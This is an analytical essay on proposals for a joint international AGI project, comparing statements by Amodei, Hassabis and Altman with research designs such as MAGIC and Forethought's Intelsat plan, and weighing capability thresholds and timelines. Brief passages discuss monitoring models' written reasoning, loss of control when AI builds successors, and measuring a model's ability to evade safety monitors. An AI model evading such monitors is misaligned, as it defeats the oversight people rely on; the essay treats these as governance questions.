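By June 2026 Amodei had worked out a plan for international cooperation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, and help defend each other against hostile uses of AI. Members would deny chips to countries outside the coalition, but it would admit less closely aligned countries that met its standards, in the hope that the whole world would eventually join.

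Amodei's plan does not include a joint project to build frontier AI, and he did not mention CERN. The coalition's member states would coordinate but keep full authority over their own affairs. His closest proposal to joint development was for members to work together on defence, ensuring that they had enough classified computing power, AI-driven research and AI-powered drones. Governments could do this while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google continued to build their own models.

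Amodei did not explicitly reject a joint project in the June essay either, but one of his arguments could count against it, or at least against a badly designed one. He wrote that AI would soon be so capable that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of it, and that each needed checks on its power. A single laboratory under government control might remove some of those checks, although a well-designed one with many member states might add others.

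Chinese scientists might work on the last steps to AGI alongside American scientists under Hassabis's plan. Under Amodei's, China could not buy the chips to attempt those steps at home unless it accepted the coalition's terms, which include giving up AI-powered repression. China would therefore have to change how it governs in order to join.

Amodei has left room for stronger measures. He wrote in June that the most powerful AI might soon be less like cars or aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that could be made into weapons, and might then need more aggressive regulation. He also thought that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind" those already visible in cybersecurity. This sounds closer to the evidence of imminent danger that he said in 2025 might be a reason to work with China. So far, however, he has asked for mandatory testing, a democratic coalition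 and, since September, agreed limits on pace, which is a considerable change from January. None of these measures would involve the companies building AGI together.

He has tried to influence other companies more by example than through joint work. He told the CFR audience that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly to avoid starting a race, and that this probably had real commercial costs. ChatGPT started the race anyway. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous, was a more successful example. He said other companies adopted similar policies within months. But copying a safety policy is far easier than giving up one's own laboratory, so this success is weak evidence that companies would join a common project.

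### Opposition from Meta and Nvidia

Some company heads object even to much weaker arrangements. Anthropic recently gave members of Congress a draft bill that would let the US Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 people. The chief executives of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, oppose this kind of regulation. According to Long, they argue that it would overburden newer developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

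The same argument would apply with more force to a CERN-like final stage, though it was not about one. A new company might be able to afford safety tests, but a merger of the leading laboratories could leave it facing a single competitor with government backing. Zuckerberg and Huang would also matter in practice, because Meta could carry on as a rival outside the project and Nvidia sells many of the chips that inspectors would have to track.

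### Positions on a joint final stage

| Speaker | Date | Joint project? | Who takes part | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January 2026 | Yes, for the final steps to AGI | The world's best scientists, with philosophers and economists | AGI is near; international cooperation has to improve |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | May 2023 | One of two options, for superintelligence | Major governments and many existing developers | None |
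| Altman | October 2026 | One of three endgames; he prefers an inspection agency | The main AI companies and cooperating countries | Large-scale coordination; OpenAI cannot give ground meanwhile |
| Altman and Brockman | November 2026 | No, agreed limits on superintelligence | AI laboratories | Safeguards before each step up |
| Amodei | March 2025 | No, narrow safety cooperation | The United States and China | More is possible if strong evidence shows that danger is imminent |
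| Amodei | January 2026 | No, separate companies under common rules | Democratic countries | Chip controls hold autocracies back |
| Amodei | June 2026 | No, a coalition of sovereign states | Democracies first, ideally every country | Members meet the coalition's standards |

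## How specific is the proposal?

Company leaders have sketched who might take part in a joint final stage and who might use its results. They have not explained who would pay, and none appears to have discussed how a member could leave. Researchers have gone into far more detail, down to voting shares and the location of data centres. But their proposals differ so much that a leader who endorses "a CERN for AI" is not endorsing any particular design.

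Miles Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on policy, when he wrote the essay *My recent lecture at Berkeley* around the end of 2024. It lists what the phrase leaves open, including the project's goals and legal status, the countries involved, and what they and the companies would get for joining. It is also unclear whether the project would absorb existing AI development or run beside it. Brundage thinks different choices could lead to very different outcomes.

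For a project that takes the last steps to AGI, most of this comes down to eight questions:

- Who may join?
- What do members pool: staff, computing power, unpublished methods, or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)?
- Who pays?
- Who decides?
- What does the project publish, and what does it keep secret?
- Who owns the result, and who may use it?
- What happens to developers outside?
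- How does a member leave?

### What company leaders have answered

Hassabis has mostly described the project's members as the best minds in the world, including philosophers and economists. He has not explained whether they would join as individuals, as employees on loan from Google and its rivals, or as delegates of their governments. Some countries would presumably be excluded, since he told Perrigo in 2025 that AI's benefits must reach good actors while bad ones, up to "rogue nations", are denied access to it. He did not name these nations or suggest who would decide which they were. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had major governments and existing developers in mind, and the "Demis plan" that Altman described would combine the main AI companies. Governments could create a project they lead by treaty, but a merger of companies would also need the consent of shareholders.

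Hassabis would pool scientists to take the final steps to AGI. They would also need a model to start from and a data centre to train it in, but he has not suggested whose. Altman's version, which is not the plan he prefers, is clearer on this point. The companies would merge, so they would have no separate models or data centres to withhold from each other.

No leader has explained who would pay. CERN splits its costs among its member countries according to national income, a formula that would not help Google and OpenAI work out what each owed.

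No one has proposed a voting rule either, although the UN-like body in Hassabis's 2025 scheme would have many decisions to make. He told Perrigo that year that international standards should cover the designs and goals developers give their systems.

The proposal partly addresses secrecy and use. Hassabis's exception to open science implies that some methods would stay secret. He reportedly wanted each country to build its own system on a shared design, whereas the "Demis plan" would supply finished models. Governments would probably care a lot about this difference, because a country that only receives a model depends on the supplier for the next one.

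To oversee developers outside the joint project, OpenAI's leaders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency in May 2023, and Hassabis wanted one by that October, according to IBTimes UK. Inspectors might find an outside project, but neither Hassabis nor OpenAI has settled whether the joint project's members would then shut it down.

The lack of any rule for leaving matters more for an AGI project than for a physics laboratory. A country that left a month before the end might know enough to finish building AGI at home, while a country leaving CERN would take knowledge that CERN publishes anyway.

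AI company leaders have not described the CERN-like final stage in enough detail for anyone to compare their proposals. Hassabis gave more detail about the standards body he proposed in July 2026, naming the country that would set it up, the main source of money and the number of days for testing. Amodei had already proposed an agency that could block unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Axios was able to compare these two proposals and concluded that the men differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

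### Two designs with Google DeepMind authors

Some of the early research on these questions came from Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) described four kinds of body that might help the world manage the technology. Three of its eleven authors worked there. Brundage was then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also an OpenAI contractor. The others were at universities and research institutes, including Oxford, Montréal, Columbia, Harvard and Stanford.

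Two of the four bodies would advise governments or set standards. The other two, the Frontier AI Collaborative and the AI Safety Project, each resemble part of what Hassabis has proposed.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain cutting-edge AI and distribute it to countries that could not otherwise get it. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, and Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries. It could develop its own systems or pay the leading companies for access to theirs. Member states and international development programmes would fund it.

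The Collaborative would mainly aim to reach people whom commercial developers serve badly because the systems cost too much or work poorly in their languages. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that it could ease competition between countries. Governments might accept strict safety rules in return for access to its models, and a country would have less to fear from falling behind if a neutral coalition also had powerful AI.

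Ho and colleagues have serious doubts about the Collaborative. Access to a model does little for a country that lacks the education and infrastructure to use it, so other kinds of development aid might achieve more. The Collaborative might also spread dangerous technology, because a general-purpose system strong enough to defend against harmful AI would be especially easy to misuse. It might therefore have to exclude countries likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that had already accepted safety rules. Ho and colleagues do not know whether the Collaborative could still be powerful enough to make the world more stable with these limits.

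The AI Safety Project is the proposal modeled on CERN and ITER. It would have a lot of computing power and many engineers, and it would recruit leading experts to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Because countries disagree about how dangerous AI is, the American and British governments, AI laboratories and civil society groups would probably have to start it, and more members would join later. The project would make its safety findings public, while members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

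Ho and colleagues worry that the Safety Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how the newest systems work and influence how colleagues build them. Researchers could hold posts in both places to reduce this problem. Access to the models is a harder problem. Companies might refuse it because an outsider who can study a model closely may be able to copy its weights, imitate it from its outputs or learn how to build another. Some research needs less access. Testers can look for dangerous abilities through an ordinary online connection, and researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights but can often use an older model.

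Hassabis's October 2023 call for a CERN for AI safety fits this design well, but his later statements do not. Scientists building the last stage of AGI would need the newest weights rather than an older model, as well as the companies' best methods. Ho and colleagues thought companies would be most reluctant to share these.

Neither design includes a budget, a voting rule or a way to withdraw. Ho and colleagues were describing the possibilities and do not claim that their four bodies are the most promising.

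### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, none of whom worked at a frontier developer, went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and everyone else would have to stop.

Governments would enforce the ban by limiting computing power, which is easier to detect than ideas or data. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations for training a single model. Member countries would order cloud providers, which already track how much computing their customers use, to block larger training runs, and would check that other members did the same. Later they would also record who owned advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or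 detect fraud, could continue.

A fixed limit would not work for long, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time. As the limit fell, the ban would cover smaller developers, and governments would have more developers to monitor.

Scientists in the laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger systems slowly, and only after succeeding. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas. The plan thus depends on the same missing proof of safety as the plan Hassabis reportedly described in 2024.

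MAGIC would be secretive, unlike CERN. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, cut off from the internet, and submit to background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not work on similar projects after they left. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.

Any country could join the ban and share in the benefits, which would at first be scientific discoveries made with narrow AI. Far fewer people would see the advanced research. These two levels of membership could allow the consortium to include countries that did not trust one another with the technology. However, a government might hesitate to ban its own companies' work for the sake of a laboratory it could not inspect freely.

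Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that safer designs may be less capable, and that a single secret laboratory could slow down safety research. They mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They also set aside whether governments would agree to the ban. MAGIC gives the firmest answer about developers outside the project, but mostly by assuming the political agreement that Hassabis finds so difficult. The proposal has no formula for sharing the cost, no voting rule, and no rule for countries that want to leave, though it does restrict what scientists may do after leaving.

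### Intelsat for AGI

A more recent design is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a scientific laboratory like CERN or a military programme like the Manhattan Project is a poor model for AGI because AGI would have mainly commercial uses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a plan with a draft treaty. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, which is a different test from Hassabis's. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AI had passed the test.

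The collaboration would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the chip industry depends on them. Other countries, including China, and very large companies could buy in later. Taiwan is also important to chipmaking, but it would not be a founder, in the hope that China would then be more willing to join.

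The project would divide its shares as follows:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that accept the limits on training, whether or not they join | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and at that price the American share would be $520 billion.

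Votes would also be allocated by share, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to release its weights, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Forethought limits other countries' real influence to a few decisions because it believes this makes the project more acceptable to Washington and less likely to become bureaucratic.

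Other countries would also need protection in case the United States tried to seize the project once AGI existed. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could shut them all down with a kill switch. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

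The project would hire one or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than absorb them, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The models would belong to the project, which could vote to hand over the commercial rights. Companies would sacrifice much less than in Altman's merger, and the winner of the contract might sacrifice nothing. The losers would be worse off, because member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved them and could check that the resulting AI could not automate AI research.

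Countries outside the project that respected the limit and did not attack members would receive part of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest would lose all AI-related trade with members.

Forethought admits that the list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. The plan's author favours an international project only tentatively, is almost certain that many of the details are wrong, and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. The plan also has no clause on leaving. The kill switches would help the founders if a partner betrayed them, but not if a partner gave notice, kept its promises until it left, and took home what its scientists had learned.

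Brundage comes closer to an answer, because his plan controls what each member can learn and when. Companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centres together, then cooperate on safety research and agree on a plan for making AI more capable. They would pool their most valuable methods and computing power only after that. If they did so earlier, he argues, thieves would probably get them. Teams might also keep some discoveries from one another, so that a departing member could take only part of the project's knowledge.

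Contributions could start small. One company might put in 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Brundage suggests letting randomly chosen citizens make some of the decisions, because a company or country with a secret project could otherwise use its vote to slow the others down. He asks, but does not answer, how members could "gracefully" wind up the project if it failed. He is also unsure what to do about military uses, and leaves the commercial rights open, explaining that he "ran out of steam" after about 10,000 words.

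CFG's recent blueprint is for a European laboratory rather than a global one. It models the laboratory's organisation on ARPA, the American defence research agency known for giving its programme managers unusual freedom. Even if the laboratory worked perfectly, it would leave the final stage of building AGI to American and Chinese companies unless it overtook them.

### Does vagueness keep options open?

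Leaving the details out is defensible. Governments that distrust each other can sometimes agree on a principle before they can agree on terms, and a figure such as 52 per cent for the United States might end talks with China at once. Details also go out of date. The limit Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 is a thousand times lower than the one in Forethought's 2026 plan. If Hassabis had named the members of a joint project in 2022, before ChatGPT, his list would probably look outdated today.

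Researchers who have written detailed plans accept part of this defence. Brundage thinks creating a trustworthy way of making decisions is more important than settling everything in advance, and Forethought wants to avoid fixing major decisions too early. But their plans specify who would decide the matters they leave open. The organisation Forethought proposes could change the limit on training as technology improved, under voting rules its members had already accepted. Hassabis has also left open who would decide, so his proposal gives nobody the job of settling the rest later.

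The objection is that nobody can accept or refuse such a proposal. Google's board cannot vote on whether the best minds in the world should collaborate, and a finance ministry cannot budget for it. A company can praise the idea without promising anything, or ignore it without having to explain why.

Brundage came to a similar view after he lectured on the subject. A student asked why a CERN for AI was controversial, and he replied that it might go against some parties' interests. He later decided that this answer was wrong and that the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that accounted for what companies and countries want. He may be too hopeful, since a detailed plan would also show the losers what they would lose. But they could then object to particular terms and bargain over them.

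A detailed plan also lets other people find its mistakes. In Forethought's plan, companies can buy shares from the 23 per cent on sale, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of them and only the remaining shares counted, the American 52 per cent would become about 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. The main proposal would still require five other founders to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits that condition, so it might let the United States decide everything by itself, which the plan is supposed to prevent. Negotiators could easily correct this because it is written down.

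When a proposal is vague, other people fill in the gaps, as with the merger in Altman's "Demis plan". Anyone who dislikes mergers now has a reason to oppose the plan, though Hassabis may never have had a merger in mind.

Forethought also argues for detail on the grounds that some event might suddenly make politicians much more willing to act, and they would then adopt whatever plan was ready. If Hassabis's idea were still a few sentences long, they might choose a project run by the United States alone, because one government can organise that faster.

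The objection seems stronger than the defence, at least if AGI is as close as Hassabis expects. He could have answered it without writing a treaty, by saying what he thought Google should contribute and who should have authority over those contributions. Even as head of Google DeepMind, he could not have promised Google's model weights on his own, but he could have recommended terms for other companies to respond to.

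### Leaders' statements and researchers' designs

| Question | Company leaders | Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | AI Safety Project (2023) | MAGIC (2023) | Intelsat for AGI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Top scientists (Hassabis); governments and developers (OpenAI, 2023); the main companies ("Demis plan") | Governments and companies; perhaps only peaceful states | A few governments, laboratories and civil society groups, then others | Any country that accepts the ban | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies |
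| What do members pool? | Talent (Hassabis); the companies' AI work ("Demis plan") | Money and safety expertise | Experts, computing and access to models | All advanced AI development | Money, computing and contracted work |
| Who pays? | No answer | Member states and development programmes | Members, with no formula | Member states, with no formula | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
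| Who decides? | A UN-like body (Hassabis, 2025), with no voting rule | No voting rule | No voting rule | No voting rule | Votes follow shares; major decisions need two-thirds |
| What is secret? | Some AGI methods (Hassabis) | Model weights, at least in part | Companies' models; safety findings are public | Nearly everything until reviewers clear it | Model weights, unless members vote to release them |
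| Who owns or uses the result? | Each country builds its own (Hassabis, 2024) or receives models ("Demis plan") | Members get access | Everyone uses safety findings; members share inventions | Members share the benefits | The project owns the models; members share profits |
| What happens outside? | Inspections; no stated ban | Companies carry on | Companies carry on | A ban above a computing limit | Approval needed above a limit, or loss of AI trade |
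| How does a member leave? | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer for countries | No answer |

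## Can cooperation begin only at the last stage, and would that make AGI safer?

In most versions of Hassabis's plan, companies compete until AGI is close and only then start to work together. This would keep some advantages of competition and spare the companies years of shared control. But the plan works only if someone recognises the last stage while there is still time to act, and if the leading company agrees to join just when its lead is most valuable.

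### The case for waiting

Competition has probably brought people useful AI sooner than a careful international laboratory would have. Hassabis acknowledged this to Cleo Abram, listing faster progress and early public access among the race's advantages. A newer example is Project Glasswing, which looks for flaws in the world's most important software. In its first weeks, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If developers had taken the extra decade or two Hassabis would have liked, many of those flaws might have stayed open to anyone else who found them.

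Competition also lets developers try several approaches at once, which helps while nobody knows which one leads to AGI. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) presented, Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's early game-playing system failed to win a single point at Pong for what felt like six months, and that he wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. His team later misjudged how far Transformers could go. A single global laboratory might have pursued the wrong approach for years, with no outside competitors to show that it was wrong.

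Waiting also lets safety researchers learn what kind of system they have to make safe. A world laboratory that opened in 2012 would probably have studied programs that learn games by trial and error. One of today's safety methods is to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which nobody could have tested until models reasoned in writing.

Anthropic thinks that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them, and methods for securing and monitoring them would matter much more. If most of the risk comes in this last stage, companies could avoid most of it by cooperating for a few years instead of decades, which is the most important argument for starting only then.

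Some serious dangers have arrived before the last stage, though. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that it caught governments and businesses unprepared, and Hassabis called this "a good warning shot across the bow" in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. The case for waiting to build AI together is therefore no reason to put off safety tests or research on controlling AI, and Hassabis wants work on safety to speed up now.

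### Signs that the final stage has begun

A joint project that starts only at the last stage needs a capability threshold, a measured level of AI ability at which the companies would start to pool their work. The threshold has to be low enough for the companies to have warning well before AGI, and outsiders have to be able to check whether a company has reached it.

Hassabis's test for AGI would come too late to signal when cooperation should begin. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would check whether a system that knew only the physics before Einstein's discoveries could make them itself. A system that passed would arguably be AGI already, so there would be no last steps left to share.

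Ordinary benchmarks give earlier signals, but models quickly reach near-perfect scores on them. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in software, scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100 per cent in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, scores rose from about 20 per cent to nearly full marks in fifteen months. If negotiators had chosen either benchmark as their threshold, models could have passed it before the negotiations finished.

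A better measure is the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured in the time they take people. By Anthropic's account, this was about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The length now doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a threshold set at tasks that take a person one working week would give about eight months' warning before AI could do a month's work alone. But METR, an independent organisation that runs this test, put Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

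Computing power is easier to check than ability, but Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ calculations may be too high to help. Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, less than a tenth of that limit.

The automation of AI research is the threshold closest to the danger. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also regularly tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

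Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour, and had models suggest what to do next. A second model, given the outcome of each session, rated the AI's suggestion above the human's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April. The increase shows that the models are getting better, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement.

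These figures describe a gradual change, and it is hard to say which one marks the start of the last stage. Anthropic admits that counting lines of code overstates productivity. In its March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, but Anthropic thinks the true gain was lower. Hassabis told Axios in May that coding agents were only a "soft" form of self-improvement.

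Outsiders have also struggled to check such figures. METR assessed Anthropic in October and estimated that the company's models had made about two years' progress in one year (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways. Governments could hardly order companies to merge based on numbers they were not allowed to see.

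Anthropic has since offered to publish more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures. If other companies did the same, outsiders could compare the trends, but someone would still have to decide which level was high enough to act on.

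### Pachocki's perplexity figures

The common limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested in November 2026 would rest mainly on one number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that today's AI gets most of its intelligence from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Later training mostly uses what the model has already learned. Better prediction should therefore be a sign that more capable AI is coming.

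Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers give it text it has not seen and record the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that it assigned to the n tokens that actually followed. The average loss is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were picking at random among four tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is L, and lower values are better.

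Yang Liang (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the levels at which new abilities appeared in OpenAI's models:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason effectively in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | Transform work in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solve one long-open mathematical problem after another |
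| 0.68 to 0.70 (projected) | Unknown abilities, which nobody yet has tests for |

A safety milestone for crossing one of Pachocki's limits could be a better tool for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He warns that AI is beginning to contribute ideas for pretraining, and that this could lead to a rapid series of breakthroughs as early as 2027, faster than safety methods can improve.

Perplexity has an advantage as a warning because developers can measure it right after pretraining. Kaplan agrees that it helps forecast how strong the finished model will be. A company could therefore learn that it was nearing a limit before it had a powerful agent running on its computers.

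But the scale does not show where AGI begins. Pachocki matched abilities to numbers after the models existed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which number. Text also contains an unknown amount of randomness that no model can predict, which sets a floor on perplexity. Near that floor, a tiny fall in perplexity might bring a large gain in intelligence.

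The figures also did not reflect much of the recent progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Companies watching only this score would have seen little reason to cooperate while AI learned to reason. The score then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and again with OpenAI's next internal model.

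Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that even the shape of OpenAI's own curve could be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki twelve days later with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137. A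 limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan concludes that loss sets a rough lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A joint project would need an upper bound more, to tell whether the last stage was still far off. A high loss would not show that, although a very low loss would be good evidence that the last stage had begun.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by changing their training in a way that worsens the loss but not the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as any other.

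The remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Kaplan thinks this could make AI less likely to do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

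Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capabilities index rose by about 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall, or 52 per cent of the normal pace (range 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and a threshold set today would go out of date. After two years, models at the same perplexity would score about 14 points higher, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

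Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add three other measures: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Together, these measures would be better than any single number for recognising the last stage, because a company would find it harder to look unready on all of them. Someone with authority would still have to decide when the measures, taken together, are high enough. Pachocki and Kaplan want these measures for pacing separate companies, and neither proposed them as a signal to merge. A false alarm used for pacing might delay companies by a few months. One that started a merger would end their independence, so they would probably insist on stronger evidence and therefore act later.

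### Is there enough time?

The warning also has to come early enough. If an institution takes five years to set up and the shared work takes two, the warning must come seven years before AGI would otherwise exist.

CERN took almost five years to set up. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, and eleven countries agreed to set up a provisional council in February 1952. CERN's convention came into force on 29 September 1954, and its first accelerator started running in 1957.

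Hassabis does not expect to have that long. In May 2026 he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though 2029 was possible. At Stanford the next month he gave it three to five years, or roughly 2030 give or take a year, according to The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he had shortened his forecast to two to three years, or October 2029 at the latest.

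The table applies CERN's timetable to three possible starting dates.

| If governments had started in | Provisional council | Convention in force |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, when Hassabis called for a CERN for AI safety | December 2025 | August 2028 |
| January 2026, when he spoke in Davos | March 2028 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | February 2029 | September 2031 |

If governments start now, the convention would come into force near the end of the range Hassabis gave in mid-2026, and two to three years after the dates he gave in October. For it to be ready by October 2029, they would have had to start around the beginning of 2025. In each case, the scientists would have little time to do the work.

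A joint AGI project could be quicker to set up than CERN in some respects. The data centres already exist, whereas CERN had to build its machines, and a few companies could sign a contract without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. If governments started now, a provisional council like CERN's would just fit within Hassabis's October forecast. But CERN's founders were twelve European states with little commercial money at stake. An agreement that included the United States and China, and took AGI away from some of the world's most valuable companies, would probably take longer.

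Hassabis may also be wrong about the date. Anthropic describes a scenario where progress levels off, perhaps because developers run short of chips or electricity, or because more training does not produce good research judgement. It considers this unlikely, but says it would give governments the most time to adapt. An agreed slowdown would also give them time, if it were long enough. In November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, far less than the roughly 250 weeks it took to found CERN.

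The most promising approach is to found the institution before it starts work. Governments and companies could agree now on its membership, funding, voting rules and the level of AI capability at which they would start pooling their models. Members would still begin cooperating on AGI itself late, but they would already have negotiated the terms. Hassabis has not proposed this, and his plan leaves out the details it would require.

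### The leader gives up the most

Companies could also negotiate an early agreement more fairly, because nobody would know who was going to win. Suppose six companies had equal chances of building AGI first. Each could trade its one-in-six chance of owning AGI for a sixth of a shared project and, on average, lose nothing. If one company's chance had risen to 60 per cent, it would give up almost three-quarters of its expected ownership by accepting an equal share. It would demand a larger share or refuse to join, while the companies behind it would be the most eager to merge.

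Unequal shares, like the American majority in Forethought's plan, could solve part of this. A leading company also has a reason to join, because its owners and staff would suffer along with everyone else if it lost control of its AI. But it would have to believe that this danger was real and that the joint project would reduce it, at a time when success seemed close. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic was preparing in November to sell shares to the public at a valuation it hoped would reach $1.4 trillion. Investors who paid that price would expect a lot in return for giving up the company's independence.

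Companies already find it hard to share information that reveals far less than a model would. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures "took some consideration" because they show competitors where the company stands. Anthropic would not let METR publish evidence that might speed up its rivals. A joint final stage would require both companies to share the methods behind such figures.

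Pooling the methods could also be dangerous in itself. Each company has found ways to make AI more capable that the others lack, so combining them all might produce a sudden jump in ability in a system that none of their safety teams had studied. Brundage's plan guards against this by pooling the methods last, but a project that started in the last year or two before AGI would have to rush or skip the earlier steps.

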